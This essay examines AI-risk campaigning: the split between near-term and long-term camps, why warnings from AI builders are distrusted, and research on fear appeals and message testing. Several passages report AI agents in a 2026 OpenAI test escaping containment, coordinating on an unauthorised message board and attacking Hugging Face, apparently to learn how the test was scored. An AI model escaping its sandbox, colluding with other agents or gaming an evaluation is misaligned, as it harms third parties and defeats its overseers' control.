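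In 2018 Seth Baum, who studies catastrophic risks, argued that the divide between researchers who worry about near-term AI and those who worry about long-term AI matters less than the one between people who develop AI out of intellectual curiosity and people who want it to benefit society. In his view, both groups of worried researchers belong on the same side, and both gain when the field takes its effects on society more seriously. The following year, Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge argued that near-term and long-term concerns were connected, because work on making present systems understandable and accountable could also help with later ones, and the rules governments adopt now would shape what they can do in future.

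In *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022) try to connect existing AI to existential risk in detail. They borrow the idea of a risk factor, which makes an existential catastrophe more likely without directly causing one. A war between great powers is the standard example, because it could lead to the use of nuclear or biological weapons. They suggest that existing AI may act similarly, for example by contributing to an arms race between states or by giving governments more power over their citizens through surveillance. If so, people who campaign against facial recognition today are also working to reduce existential risk.

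The links that Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen describe between present harms and extinction give people who fear extinction a good reason to care about those harms. They offer less to people in the other camp, who already oppose facial recognition and do not need extinction as a reason. They also leave priorities open, since a person could accept every link and still think that most of the money should go to preventing the direct route to extinction, through a system that nobody can control.

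In 2021 Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas proposed a less ambitious and probably more practical approach, based on the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's idea of an "incompletely theorized agreement", in which people settle on a policy without agreeing on the reasons for it. Both camps might support outside inspection of AI companies, for instance, one to find discrimination and the other to find dangerous capabilities. The nuclear freeze worked in much the same way, since activists who disagreed about what drove the arms race could all sign Randall Forsberg's proposal. But those activists agreed that nuclear war was the danger, while the AI camps disagree about what the danger is. Their agreement may therefore hold only for policies that serve both purposes. It may break down over a worldwide pause, which would do little for people already harmed by existing software.

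Joint campaigns followed some years later. The Pro-Human AI Declaration and the Freeze AI Now coalition, both from 2026, brought campaigners who fear extinction together with unions, religious leaders and consumer groups. The proposals for reconciliation probably deserve little credit for this. The latest of them had come out four years earlier, and the new allies were mostly organisations whose members had come to worry about AI for their own reasons, rather than the researchers the proposals were meant to reconcile.

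## Why are technologists who give warnings dismissed?

During 2026, many of the people who build advanced AI, and so know it most directly, asked governments to help slow the work down. In September, PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) described these warnings as running into "political intransigence in Washington". Eleven weeks later, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) found no new laws and no real enforcement.

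Many people doubt the judgment or motives of technologists who warn about what they build. Some politicians believe them, however. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* (2026) quotes a congresswoman who asked how many more engineers and scientists would have to warn of catastrophe before Congress regulated the industry.

### How people judge a messenger

*Constructing and influencing perceived authenticity in science communication* summarises a standard account of trust by the management researchers Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, in which people consider whether a speaker understands the subject (expertise), tells the truth (integrity) and wishes them well (benevolence). When a company gives the warning, benevolence is largely a matter of whether the company gains when its listeners gain and loses when they lose.

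The psychologists Fiske and Dupree (2014) write in *Gaining trust as well as respect in communicating to motivated audiences* that people first decide, quickly, whether a speaker is on their side, and only then whether the speaker is competent. Scientists tend to do better on the second judgment than on the first. "People do believe we have the knowledge," Fiske said in the Association for Psychological Science's *A Matter of Trust — and Narrative*, but many suspect scientists of wanting research money or of trying to hurt corporations.

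People who work on AI have the same problem, but worse. *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative* (Walter, Ophir and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 1,716 American adults in February 2025, using ratings from 1 (worst) to 5 (best).

| Quality | AI scientists | Scientists in general | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competent | 3.65 | 3.91 | 0.26 |
| Trustworthy | 2.97 | 3.56 | 0.59 |
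| Share my values | 2.67 | 3.19 | 0.52 |
| Avoid unintended consequences | 2.33 | 2.85 | 0.52 |
| Do not cut corners | 2.80 | 2.91 | 0.11 |

The gap in trustworthiness is more than twice the gap in competence. Party politics explains little of it, since liberals and conservatives differed by only 0.28 points in their overall view of AI science, compared with 0.85 for science in general. The survey asked about AI scientists, including university researchers, so it does not directly measure trust in company heads.

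People who give AI scientists low ratings may still accept their warnings. AI scientists scored worst on unintended consequences, and the worried ones make a similar criticism of their own field. Someone who thinks AI scientists are reckless can also conclude that the technology is dangerous. Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, told Curi (2026), in *Washington's message to AI execs*, "You cannot trust billionaires to make decisions to keep us safe." His argument supports regulating AI companies, but not letting them write the rules.

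### Bill Joy and the charge of tunnel vision

In April 2000, *Wired* magazine published *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us* by Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems. Joy warned about genetic engineering, robotics and nanotechnology (building machines on the scale of molecules). Nuclear weapons require rare materials and large plants, but a small group might be able to misuse these newer technologies, whose products might also copy themselves. Joy proposed that humanity give up some lines of research. The essay caused a great stir, partly because Joy clearly understood computers, but no mass movement followed.

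John Seely Brown, the chief scientist of Xerox, and the researcher Paul Duguid replied that year in *A Response to Bill Joy and the Doom-and-Gloom Technofuturists*. They argued that technologists have tunnel vision, projecting a technology forward without considering the governments, courts, customers and protesters who will react to it. For example, genetically modified food had recently looked unstoppable until public opposition made companies retreat. Brown and Duguid did not question Joy's honesty, but they also thought that self-copying nanomachines and thinking robots were much further away than he supposed.

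Brown and Duguid's criticism of technologists is fair, since someone who knows how to build a machine may know little about how a society will respond to it. But their example makes their reply less reassuring, because people resisted genetically modified food after others had alarmed them about it. If society protects itself by reacting to warnings, readers who take the reply as a reason to ignore warnings weaken that protection.

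### Science fiction and false alarms

Critics also dismiss warnings about AI for sounding like films. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argue that *The Matrix* and *Terminator* help people imagine a loss of control but also lead them to associate it with superhero villains. Technologists make the same criticism of one another. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, complained in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) that some of the least sensible voices of 2023 and 2024 had used language "reminiscent of religion or science fiction", though eight months later he was calling for a slowdown himself.

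A warning's resemblance to science fiction is poor evidence for or against it. H. G. Wells described atomic bombs in a 1914 novel, decades before they were built, while the time travel in other novels of the period remains fiction. A better test is whether anything like the feared event has happened on a smaller scale. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI revealed in July 2026 that its AI agents had escaped a locked testing environment and hacked into at least two outside companies. Escape has therefore been documented, but whether a later system could do the same on a scale that threatens humanity remains an open question.

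Earlier warnings that came to nothing are a more reasonable ground for doubt. In February 2019, OpenAI withheld the full version of its text generator GPT-2 because it feared misuse, then released it nine months later after finding no strong evidence of misuse. In 2023, an open letter called for a six-month pause in training more powerful AI models. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writes that a pause made little sense then because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. People who remember both episodes might reasonably wait before believing the next warning.

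A warning can also look false because people acted on it. Programmers had long stored years as two digits to save memory, so many computers would read the year 2000 as 1900. During the 1990s, specialists warned that this "Y2K" bug might disrupt banks, power grids and hospitals. Governments and companies spent an estimated $300 billion on repairs, and very little went wrong on 1 January 2000. Many people concluded that the specialists had exaggerated, perhaps to sell their services.

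The quiet New Year in 2000 was weak evidence that the Y2K bug had been trivial. Suppose someone thought the bug was equally likely to be serious or trivial, and that repairs had a 95 percent chance of preventing a disaster if it was serious. A trivial bug would cause no disaster. When nothing happened, their estimate of the chance that the bug was serious should have fallen only from 50 percent to about 49 percent (0.475 ÷ 0.975).

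Places that made few Y2K repairs are better evidence of how serious the bug was. If a serious bug would have caused a disaster in such a place four times out of five, a quiet New Year there should lower the estimated chance that the bug was serious from 50 percent to about 17 percent (0.1 ÷ 0.6). The economist John Quiggin argued that much of the spending had been unnecessary, because countries that did little fared about as well as those that did a lot. Defenders of the repairs reply that those countries relied less on computers and benefited from software that others had already fixed.

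The Y2K bug caused harm in some places that failed to fix it. In Sheffield, England, a hospital computer miscalculated pregnant women's ages, and more than 150 of them received wrong Down's syndrome screening results. The danger was therefore real, though Quiggin is probably right that some of the money spent on fixing the bug was wasted.

People who campaign about AI risks could face the same difficulty. Amodei warned in September 2026 that within six to twelve months, a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the entire internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers. If companies improve their safeguards and no such takeover happens, critics will be able to cite the forecast as another false alarm. Campaigners can partly protect themselves by recording near misses and saying in advance what they expect to see if the safeguards fail.

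### Are the warnings advertising?

Doubts about technologists' motives are hard to answer with evidence about the technology. When a company warns that its product could overpower humanity, it implies that the product is extraordinarily capable, so some critics treat the warning as advertising. If advertising were the whole explanation, the warnings should have begun when the companies had something to sell, and they should help sales.

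In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) dates his work on AI's risks to 2016, about five years before he helped found Anthropic. That timing does not fit the claim that technologists give warnings to promote their products. Researchers with no AI product have given similar warnings.

Giving warnings has a mixed effect on business. *Anthropic Branded Itself as the Ethical AI Company* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that Anthropic's share sale in November valued it at $1.5 trillion, so its warnings had evidently not frightened investors away. But *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company told those investors its views on safety could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action". Companies list every risk they can think of in such filings, partly because shareholders may sue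 over an omission, so the statement proves little by itself.

The reaction in Washington gives it some support, because the warnings have failed badly as advertising to politicians. Senator Bernie Moreno, an Ohio Republican, wrote to Amodei to complain about "panic-inducing commentary", and Curi found that even officials who favour AI wished the founders of AI companies would stop talking and build their products safely.

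A weaker version of the accusation still holds, because even a sincere warning can attract investors and engineers, which gives a company a reason to keep repeating it in whatever form attracts them most. Lawmakers told Curi that executives too often switched between promising prosperity and predicting doom, sometimes in the same appearance. People who hear both may reasonably suspect that executives choose the message to suit the audience.

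### Are the companies trying to shut out rivals?

Regulatory capture happens when an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries usually obtain regulation for their own benefit, for instance to keep out competitors. David Sacks, a technology investor who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, criticized Amodei's November 2026 proposals as regulatory capture.

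Amodei had suggested that Congress require risk assessments, independent audits and outside evaluators inside AI companies. A company would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one, and the government could block training or releases. Sacks called this "regulatory capture" because only large companies can absorb the fixed costs. If compliance cost $20 million a year, that would be 0.2 percent of revenue for a company that earns $10 billion and 40 percent for one that earns $50 million.

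The arithmetic is sound, but it matters only if the law covers both companies. Amodei presented the plan as legislation for frontier AI, meaning the most advanced systems, and Congress could exempt small developers. That exemption would have a drawback, because safety advocates also worry, as VandeHei and Allen note, about small models that anyone can download and customise. The waiting period would slow the leading companies most directly, but a rule that slows everyone equally also helps whoever is ahead to stay ahead.

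A rule can benefit the company that proposes it and still be a good rule. In 1983 the economist Bruce Yandle observed that both Baptists and bootleggers had supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales, the Baptists on moral grounds and the bootleggers because the bans closed their competitors for a day. The bootleggers' profits are a reason for a legislator to read the bill carefully, but they are not evidence of whether the Baptists were right.

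Other critics thought Amodei had asked for too little government involvement. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) responded to the September essay, in which Anthropic voluntarily promised to admit outside evaluators. Karpf accepted that Amodei was sincere but argued that the proposals all benefited Anthropic and that the company could drop them when they got in the way. Karpf also argued that the evaluators would sit beside much better-paid employees and that many would eventually apply for jobs at the company. Karpf compared the arrangement to the accounting firm Arthur Andersen's relationship with Enron, the energy company whose fraud it failed to stop.

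Amodei answered part of this in his November plan by asking for a law, and Sacks attacked that plan. Critics can say that a company proposing voluntary rules wants to escape regulation and that one proposing binding rules wants to shut out rivals. Karpf conceded that nobody could read the September essay neutrally, because readers who already thought of Amodei as "the good AI guy" would see responsibility and others would see a huckster. Since critics can accuse a company of self-interest whatever it proposes, neither accusation is much evidence about its sincerity, though both can still point to real faults in a bill.

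### Building what they fear

*David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (Bolt, 2026) reports that Sacks asked in September why AI companies need the government's permission to slow down if they think they should.

The usual answer is that these technologists face a collective action problem, which Axios calls a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose each of two companies would most like to race while the other slows down. Its second choice is for both to slow down, its third is for both to race, and its last is to slow down alone. Racing is then better for each company whatever the other does, so both race, although both would prefer that neither did. A company in this position could sincerely want a binding rule and still refuse to stop on its own.

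A company that cared only about money would behave in much the same way as a sincere one. It would keep racing, and it might ask for a rule in order to look responsible. So although a sincere company might keep building, this gives outsiders no evidence of its sincerity. The companies also helped to start the race that they say they cannot leave. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* quotes the AI researcher Daniel Filan, who suggested that something would seem wrong if people very worried about climate change had founded the three biggest oil companies.

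Joy and Amodei answered the charge in similar terms, 26 years apart. Joy wrote that he believed more reliable software made the world safer, and that he would be morally obliged to stop working on it if he came to believe the opposite. Amodei writes that he thinks people can build AI safely and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". Neither man says what evidence would change his mind, so an outsider cannot tell whether he is keeping his promise.

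The open letter *Pacing the Frontier*, published on 28 July 2026, came mostly from employees. It asked the US government to help build the tools needed to slow AI development if that ever became necessary (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reported 1,134 signatories on the first day, all from companies that build advanced AI. By early August, Willison (2026) put the number at 1,324.

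The lab employees' open letter is good evidence that the worry extends well beyond a few chief executives, but weaker evidence of what the signatories would give up. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (2026) records that Anthropic's Amodei signed it and that OpenAI endorsed it as a company, so an engineer at either company took little risk by signing. The letter also asked for the ability to slow down later, so signing it didn't commit anyone to slowing down now.

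Employees' comments to reporters may be more revealing. VandeHei and Allen cite Axios reporting that many staff at OpenAI and Anthropic now think it would be unsafe to release the strongest models they have built, and that some want to stop training new ones. Employees would be unlikely to confide this if the fear were a marketing exercise.

 

The most direct attack on a company's credibility was a statement that the Center for AI Safety organised and published on 18 November 2026, a day before Anthropic's shares began trading. Constantin (2026) reports in *'Not a safe AI company'* that the signatories rarely agree about AI.

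*The MisAnthropic Statement* says Anthropic warns that self-improving AI could escape human control "yet races to build it first". It also accuses the company of using its reputation for safety to court investors and of quietly weakening its safety pledges. The signatories include Holly Elmore of PauseAI US, who wants a halt, and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible. People who disagree about the danger can both object to Anthropic, either because they believe its warnings and think it reckless to build AI anyway, or because they think it uses exaggerated fears to gain power.

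The charge about weakened pledges deserves the most weight, because outsiders can check it. The Center for AI Safety says that in February Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. A promise to pause even if competitors didn't would have distinguished a sincere company from one that merely talks. Amodei replies that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for safety, and that it recently delayed training its next model by six weeks. The delay is a real sacrifice, but a small one compared with the promise Anthropic dropped.

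People also judge technologists who give warnings by how open they are. Curi reports that Amodei met President Trump in late September without mentioning safety incidents in which Anthropic's models had affected government websites. The company told officials on 8 October and published an account the following evening. One official accused it of "hiding the ball", while Anthropic said it had briefed the government once its reviews were complete.

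Accusations of hypocrisy fall hardest on companies that talk about the dangers of their technology, so a company can build the same technology and avoid the accusations by saying nothing.

### What a sacrifice proves

A person who gives something up is easier to believe. Suppose that half of the people who warn about AI are sincere, and that one in ten of the sincere would resign over it, compared with one in a hundred of the insincere. Someone who resigns then has a 91 percent chance of being sincere. Someone who stays still has a 48 percent chance, so under these assumptions staying is hardly evidence of insincerity, even though resigning is strong evidence of sincerity.

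When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although he expected to lose shares worth most of his family's wealth. (OpenAI later said that former staff could keep their shares.) His refusal made it hard to dismiss his warnings as advertising, though it did not make his forecasts more accurate.

Hunger strikes are an even clearer example of showing sincerity without showing expertise. In September 2025, Guido Reichstadter fasted outside Anthropic's offices in San Francisco, and Michaël Trazzi and Denys Sheremet fasted outside Google DeepMind's in London. Nobody could plausibly accuse them of doing it for money, but a fast gives onlookers no evidence about how AI systems behave. Neither company stopped developing AI, and nobody appears to have measured whether the strikes changed what the public believed.

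The closest experimental evidence comes from climate change. In *Climate Change Communicators' Carbon Footprints Affect Their Audience's Policy Support* (2019), Shahzeen Attari, David Krantz and Elke Weber found that people thought climate advocates less credible, and supported their policies less, if the advocates used a lot of energy at home. Advocates who had since cut their own emissions regained much of their credibility. This suggests that Sacks's challenge may persuade people even though the prisoner's dilemma partly answers it. It is less clear how far the result applies to AI, where a company would have to give up its main business, a bigger change than cutting energy use at home.

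### Would someone else be more persuasive?

ZME Science (2014) reports that in Fiske and Dupree's data, teachers and nurses scored highest on warmth, while people thought lawyers competent but did not trust them. Some campaigners therefore want different messengers. John Sherman, a former television producer who campaigns about AI risk, told Transformer that the movement should build "an army of surrogates who are regular people" to speak in their own communities. Parents' groups, teachers, Christian leaders and the AFL-CIO's technology institute already back *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*.

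A nurse can describe what happened when a hospital introduced AI software, and a parent can describe what a chatbot told a child. But unlike technologists, neither has special knowledge of whether a future system could escape human control, so on that subject they can only repeat what specialists say. The commentator Anton Leicht, whom Transformer also quotes, considers expert credibility one of the AI safety community's best assets and fears that a badly run popular movement would waste it.

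Clergy may persuade less than their position suggests. In a Gallup poll at the end of 2024, 76 percent of Americans rated nurses' honesty and ethics highly, but only 30 percent said the same of clergy. After Pope Francis published an encyclical on the environment in 2015, Nan Li and colleagues found that conservative Catholics, whose politics it contradicted, tended to rate the Pope as less credible on climate change if they had heard of it. Americans are much less divided by party on AI than on climate change, so religious leaders may have more room to influence their views, at least for now.

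Existing experiments provide only weak evidence about which messenger to choose. *Public perception of scientists* found that natural and medical scientists gain trust more easily than social scientists, and that scientists' sociodemographic characteristics do not seem to count strongly against them. It did not study people who warn about a technology they build. Warnings from company leaders failed with conservatives in focus groups, but these cannot show whether the same words would have worked from someone else.

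No published experiment seems to have given people the same warning about AI and varied only the speaker. Researchers could randomly attribute one text to a chief executive, an engineer who had resigned, an independent scientist, a nurse or a pastor, and give another group the text with no name. They would need to ask separately whether people trusted the speaker, believed the danger was real and would do anything about it, because people who despise the chief executive might be the most willing to sign a petition against the company.

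## Which descriptions of a distant danger move people to act?

A campaigner warning of a danger can describe the worst outcome or a milder one, and can emphasize the danger or the remedy. Psychologists have studied these choices since the 1950s, mainly in messages about smoking, cancer and other health risks. Tests of messages about AI risk are much newer, and most are much rougher.

### Does fear work?

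The best-known account of how fear appeals work is the extended parallel process model, which the communication researcher Kim Witte proposed in 1992. In this model, people who hear a warning first consider how severe the threat is and how likely it is to affect them. If the threat seems small or remote, they ignore it. If it frightens them, they consider whether the remedy works and whether they could carry it out.

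People who are satisfied on both points act to reduce the danger, for example by getting vaccinated, which Witte called danger control. The others try to get rid of the fear instead, by avoiding the subject, deciding that the danger is exaggerated or getting angry with the person who raised it. Witte called this fear control. *The Role of Agency and Threat Immediacy* describes the model as one of the most widely applied in the field. The model would have predicted trouble for the American radio campaign of 1946, which frightened listeners but gave them little to do.

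*Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) combined 248 samples totalling 27,372 people. Each study compared a frightening message with a milder one or no message, and measured attitudes, intentions or behaviour. The table gives the results as Cohen's *d*, as above for the climate consensus experiments.

| Type of message | Effect (*d*) | Share of the comparison group below the average reader |
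|---|---|---|
| All fear appeals | 0.29 | 61 percent |
| With a statement that the remedy works or that people can carry it out | 0.43 | 67 percent |
| Without such a statement | 0.21 | 58 percent |
| Asking for a single action | 0.43 | 67 percent |
| Asking for a repeated action | 0.21 | 58 percent |
| Strong fear compared with moderate fear | −0.05 | 48 percent |

Adding a remedy roughly doubled the effect. In one of the larger experiments in the analysis, by Wong and Cappella, strong warnings about smoking had no effect on people's intentions (*d* = −0.01) when the message gave them little confidence in the remedy. When it gave them more confidence, the effect was large (*d* = 0.81).

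The evidence for fear control was weaker. On average, people who received frightening messages without a remedy did slightly better than the comparison group, when they should have done worse if fear control were common. Tannenbaum and colleagues found no circumstances in which fear appeals reliably backfired. They also found no benefit from going beyond moderate fear, though only 21 samples tested this and the results varied widely.

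A frightening message may be better at collecting petition signatures than at keeping volunteers, because signing is a single action and membership of a movement involves many. Whether readers feel personally at risk also matters. A leaflet about breast cancer, for example, can warn women only that the disease kills, or also that they may get it themselves. Messages that stressed only the severity of a danger changed attitudes and intentions but did not reliably change behaviour, while messages that also stressed the reader's own risk changed all three. A warning about extinction is as severe as a warning can be and in principle covers every reader, but people can accept that everyone might die without feeling that they themselves are in danger.

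A later analysis, Bigsby and Albarracín's *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals* (2022), separated the two kinds of reassurance. Fear appeals had about twice the effect when they included an assurance that the remedy worked (0.35, compared with 0.18 without one). Telling people that they could carry it out made no difference. This is mildly encouraging for campaigns, because it is easier to argue that a treaty would work than that one reader can bring it about. But the comparison is imperfect, because a tetanus vaccine protects the person who gets it, whatever anyone else does, while a petition works only if many others sign.

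It is also unclear whether results about health apply to dangers that society faces together, such as those from AI. Bigsby and Albarracín estimated the effect at 0.55 for cancer and 0.06 for environmental and social topics. Tannenbaum and colleagues found the opposite order, with 0.16 for cancer prevention and 0.24 for environmental and social topics. The two analyses share many studies but differ in what they counted and how they adjusted for other factors. Each included only 11 to 13 environmental and social comparisons, so neither estimate for those topics is reliable.

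Researchers also know more about what people say after a warning than about what they do. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* reviewed 54 articles and found generally favourable effects on attitudes and intentions. Only one study measured behaviour, and its fear appeal made no difference to how many people got a tetanus vaccine. The lack of evidence on behaviour helps to prolong an old disagreement over whether fear appeals work. According to *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors*, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention favours them, while the Drug Free Action Alliance thinks they do not work.

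### Gloom about the climate

An experiment on climate messages shows why the choice of measure matters. Researchers tested 11 approaches on 59,440 people in 63 countries and measured belief in climate change, support for policies, willingness to share information, and effort on a task that led to real tree planting.

The gloomy message raised willingness to share information by about 12 percent, more than any other approach. But the researchers, writing for Resilience, called it "the absolute worst for motivating action", because people who read it put less effort into planting trees. It also lowered support for climate policies among people who were already sceptical. A campaign that chose its message by how often people shared it would therefore have picked the one that most discouraged tree planting.

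This is an exception to the finding that fear appeals do not backfire, and it matters here because climate change is closer to AI risk than cancer screening is. Less dramatic approaches worked better. Making climate change feel nearer strengthened belief the most, by 2.3 percent, and asking people to write a letter to someone in a future generation raised policy support the most, by 2.6 percent. These gains are small, but the letter is interesting for any campaign on behalf of people not yet born, because it gets people to spend a few minutes thinking about one of them.

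### Which dangers people pick from a list

In October 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues compared 18 short messages they had written about AI risk, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. They asked 1,063 Americans which messages would make them most likely to do something, such as sign a petition or contact a local representative.

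People who rate messages one at a time tend to give high marks to most of them. The researchers avoided this with best-worst scoring, also called MaxDiff. Each person answered 15 questions, and each question showed four of the 18 messages at random. The person picked the most and the least compelling of the four. Suppose that ten people see the same four messages and choose as follows:

| Message about | Chosen as best | Chosen as worst | Score |
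|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs | 5 | 1 | +0.4 |
| Children | 3 | 1 | +0.2 |
| Inequality | 1 | 3 | −0.2 |
| Extinction | 1 | 5 | −0.4 |

In the simplest version of the method, a message's score is the number of times people chose it as "best" minus the number of times they chose it as "worst", divided by the number of times they saw it. The jobs message scores (5 − 1) ÷ 10 = 0.4.

Of the six themes in the real study, jobs ranked first, children second and existential risk last. Existential risk ranked last or second to last in most demographic groups, and even among people aged 18 to 24 it ranked only fourth.

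The scores in the example add up to zero, so one message's score can rise only if another's falls. The scores would be the same whether all ten people or none of them were ready to sign a petition after reading any of the messages. Best-worst scoring therefore shows which message people prefer, but not whether any message leads to action.

A message can also be good at recruiting even if its average rating is low. In the example, one person in ten thought the extinction message was the best. Even the large Dutch demonstration against cruise missiles drew only a small share of the public, so a movement might gain more from a message that strongly moves a few people than from one that most people mildly prefer.

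Wording may have mattered too. The mental health theme did badly largely because of one message, in which someone described AI as a good therapist that had made them doubt what was real. Without that message, the theme's average would have been zero. Trippenbach and colleagues argue that theme mattered more than style, and the consistent results for jobs and children support this. But three sentences cover few of the ways to describe extinction.

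The message about jobs came first in the comparison, but it could still lead readers to retrain rather than take political action. In focus groups, people cared deeply about work but rarely connected it with politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

The success of the children theme has a parallel in a 1965 experiment that Tannenbaum and colleagues include. Stronger warnings about a threat to men's families changed the men's attitudes a good deal (*d* = 0.84), while stronger warnings about a threat to the nation had almost no effect (*d* = 0.01). Each comparison had fewer than 30 men, so the result is only suggestive.

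Trippenbach and colleagues use terror management theory to explain why extinction came last. According to the theory, people reminded of death defend their self-esteem and worldview, often by dismissing the reminder. They concede they have no direct evidence of this for AI, and the health research gives the theory little support. In 89 of Tannenbaum and colleagues' samples, the message explicitly mentioned death, but the theory failed to predict when this would help or hurt. Messages that mentioned death had a smaller effect on the same day (0.16, compared with 0.34), though the margins of error overlapped slightly. A simpler explanation for extinction coming last is that nearly everyone knows someone who has lost a job.

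Search data support the same conclusion. Google searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero after the 2023 statement on extinction and the international AI safety summit that followed it. They rose in August 2025, when the press reported on the suicide of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had confided in a chatbot. But search traffic follows the news, and it is weak evidence of who will still care a month later.

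The Seismic Foundation, which works to raise public concern about AI, ran the study with the campaign agency Blue State and a think tank, the Centre for Future Generations. The researchers believe that AI could cause human extinction, so they had no obvious reason to want that theme to fail. But they recommend campaigns about everyday harms, which organisations like theirs would help to design. The result may also be out of date, since the fieldwork took place nine months before a real incident made the danger easier to picture.

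### Do arguments change minds?

People may dislike a theme but still find an argument about it persuasive. AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* (2024) describes polls that tested this on about 570 Americans. Participants estimated the chance that very advanced AI would cause human extinction or leave humanity largely powerless, read one of eleven short arguments, and then estimated again. Ten were arguments for AI risk. The eleventh, a control, was only that AI might contribute a great deal to music.

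The real arguments raised estimates by an average of 1.3 percentage points. In the main poll, 20 percent of people raised their estimates, 15 percent lowered them and 65 percent did not change them. The argument about music was among the least effective at raising estimates, but people rated it the third most compelling of the eleven, so either the ratings were mostly noise or people were judging something other than the logic.

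Of the 40 people who saw counterarguments printed under the argument, 21 lowered their estimates and seven raised them. This is a bad sign for a campaign, because its opponents will supply counterarguments.

The appeal to expert opinion did worst. Participants read that experts gave extinction a substantial chance, "e.g. 5%". A commenter on the results suggested that this figure lowered participants' estimates, which is plausible because the mean starting estimate was 24 percent and the median 11. Campaigners who cite a figure they find alarming may reassure people whose own estimates were higher.

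The most effective arguments concerned ordinary human processes getting out of control, such as people using AI for bad ends or events moving too fast. Arguments that described AI as a rival species came next. This ranking is uncertain because there were only about 45 people per argument. AI Impacts called its own work "small and scrappy", but the overall result is easier to trust because its researchers take AI risk seriously and had little to gain from showing how poorly the usual arguments performed.

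The largest tests of AI messages dealt with bias rather than distant dangers. FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (May 2026) describes research with 8,255 people, nearly all of them in three survey experiments. Some messages compared AI to an amplifier that makes society's prejudices louder, or to a rigged game. Others explained how software trained on past arrests can keep sending police to the same Black neighbourhoods. The account is recent, but the institute ran the survey experiments between July 2022 and March 2023, when few people had used a chatbot.

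One early result shows how a message that helps one campaign could harm another. In a pilot with 250 people, FrameWorks Institute tested five definitions of AI as a process for finding patterns in large amounts of data. The two most effective improved people's understanding and made them less likely to think of AI as conscious. That helps a campaign about bias, since much of the bias comes from patterns in old data. But people who think of AI as a way of finding patterns may also find it harder to imagine it escaping control, much like the researchers in Field's survey who saw it as a tool. FrameWorks designed its tests with advocates who work on AI's social effects, so it had no reason to look for this problem.

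### When a forecast becomes an incident

In July and August 2026, the research firm Engagious played scripts about AI risk to groups of conservatives and liberals, who used dials to record their reactions as they listened. The July script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run leading AI companies, as the reason to worry about catastrophe. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

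Between the two rounds, the public learned more about a break-in at Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models. In July, OpenAI had been testing the hacking skills of AI agents it believed it had isolated. The evaluator METR found that about 1,200 of them had communicated on an unauthorised message board and about 700 had joined an attack on Hugging Face. They seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test was scored.

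Engagious replaced the company leaders in its August script with this story. Most participants had never heard of the break-in, and many were horrified. The firm reports that possible future disasters no longer sounded like scaremongering, because people had just heard about "science fiction becoming science reality". Participants brought up *Terminator* and *2001: A Space Odyssey* themselves. The resemblance to films, which critics use to dismiss warnings about AI, seems to have helped once participants knew of a real case.

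The result is plausible, but Engagious changed several things at once. The August script also included an admission that the risks sounded like Hollywood, and replaced a claim that AI makes people dumber with one that AI is dehumanising. Either change could have helped. The firm did not publish the number of participants or its client's name, and did not check whether participants' horror lasted.

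Some people in AI safety had expected an incident to have this effect. *AI scares and changing public beliefs*, an earlier essay, described "the next public AI scares" as a chance to shift the debate, and warned that campaigners could easily waste it. They could waste the Hugging Face case by exaggerating it. The agents escaped, coordinated and broke into another company's systems, which is alarming enough. They did not try to hurt anyone, and a campaign that implied otherwise would be easy for critics to correct.

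A message about a frightening incident also needs to offer a remedy, and research in Britain suggests that the remedy should be specific. *UK Compass*, a report based on a December 2025 survey of 2,774 adults by Diffusion.Au and CPS Insights, tested five messages about AI policy. The best messages named who was responsible, a tangible consequence and a clear solution. A hopeful message with no named actor or plan did well while people were listening, but lost its appeal when they thought about it afterwards. This agrees with the health research on remedies and with Benford and Snow's account of framing.

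The report also found that campaigners might do well to avoid politicians' vocabulary. When asked to describe AI, people spoke of brains, machines, monsters and fakes, while politicians preferred journeys, races and war. Only 2.3 percent of the public's descriptions presented AI as a journey. As with the other dial tests, the research measured how persuasive people found a message and did not track what they did afterwards.

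None of these AI message tests recorded whether people acted. Battiston and colleagues did offer people a real petition, and most of those who had said they would sign it did not. Messages ranked by what people say they would do might or might not rank the same by what people actually do.

### Three ways for a message to fail

A mild or distant message is easy to ignore. People may agree that AI needs careful oversight in the long run and then think no more about it. Putting a nearer date on the danger does not seem to help, since the date made almost no difference in Menon and Zhang's experiment.

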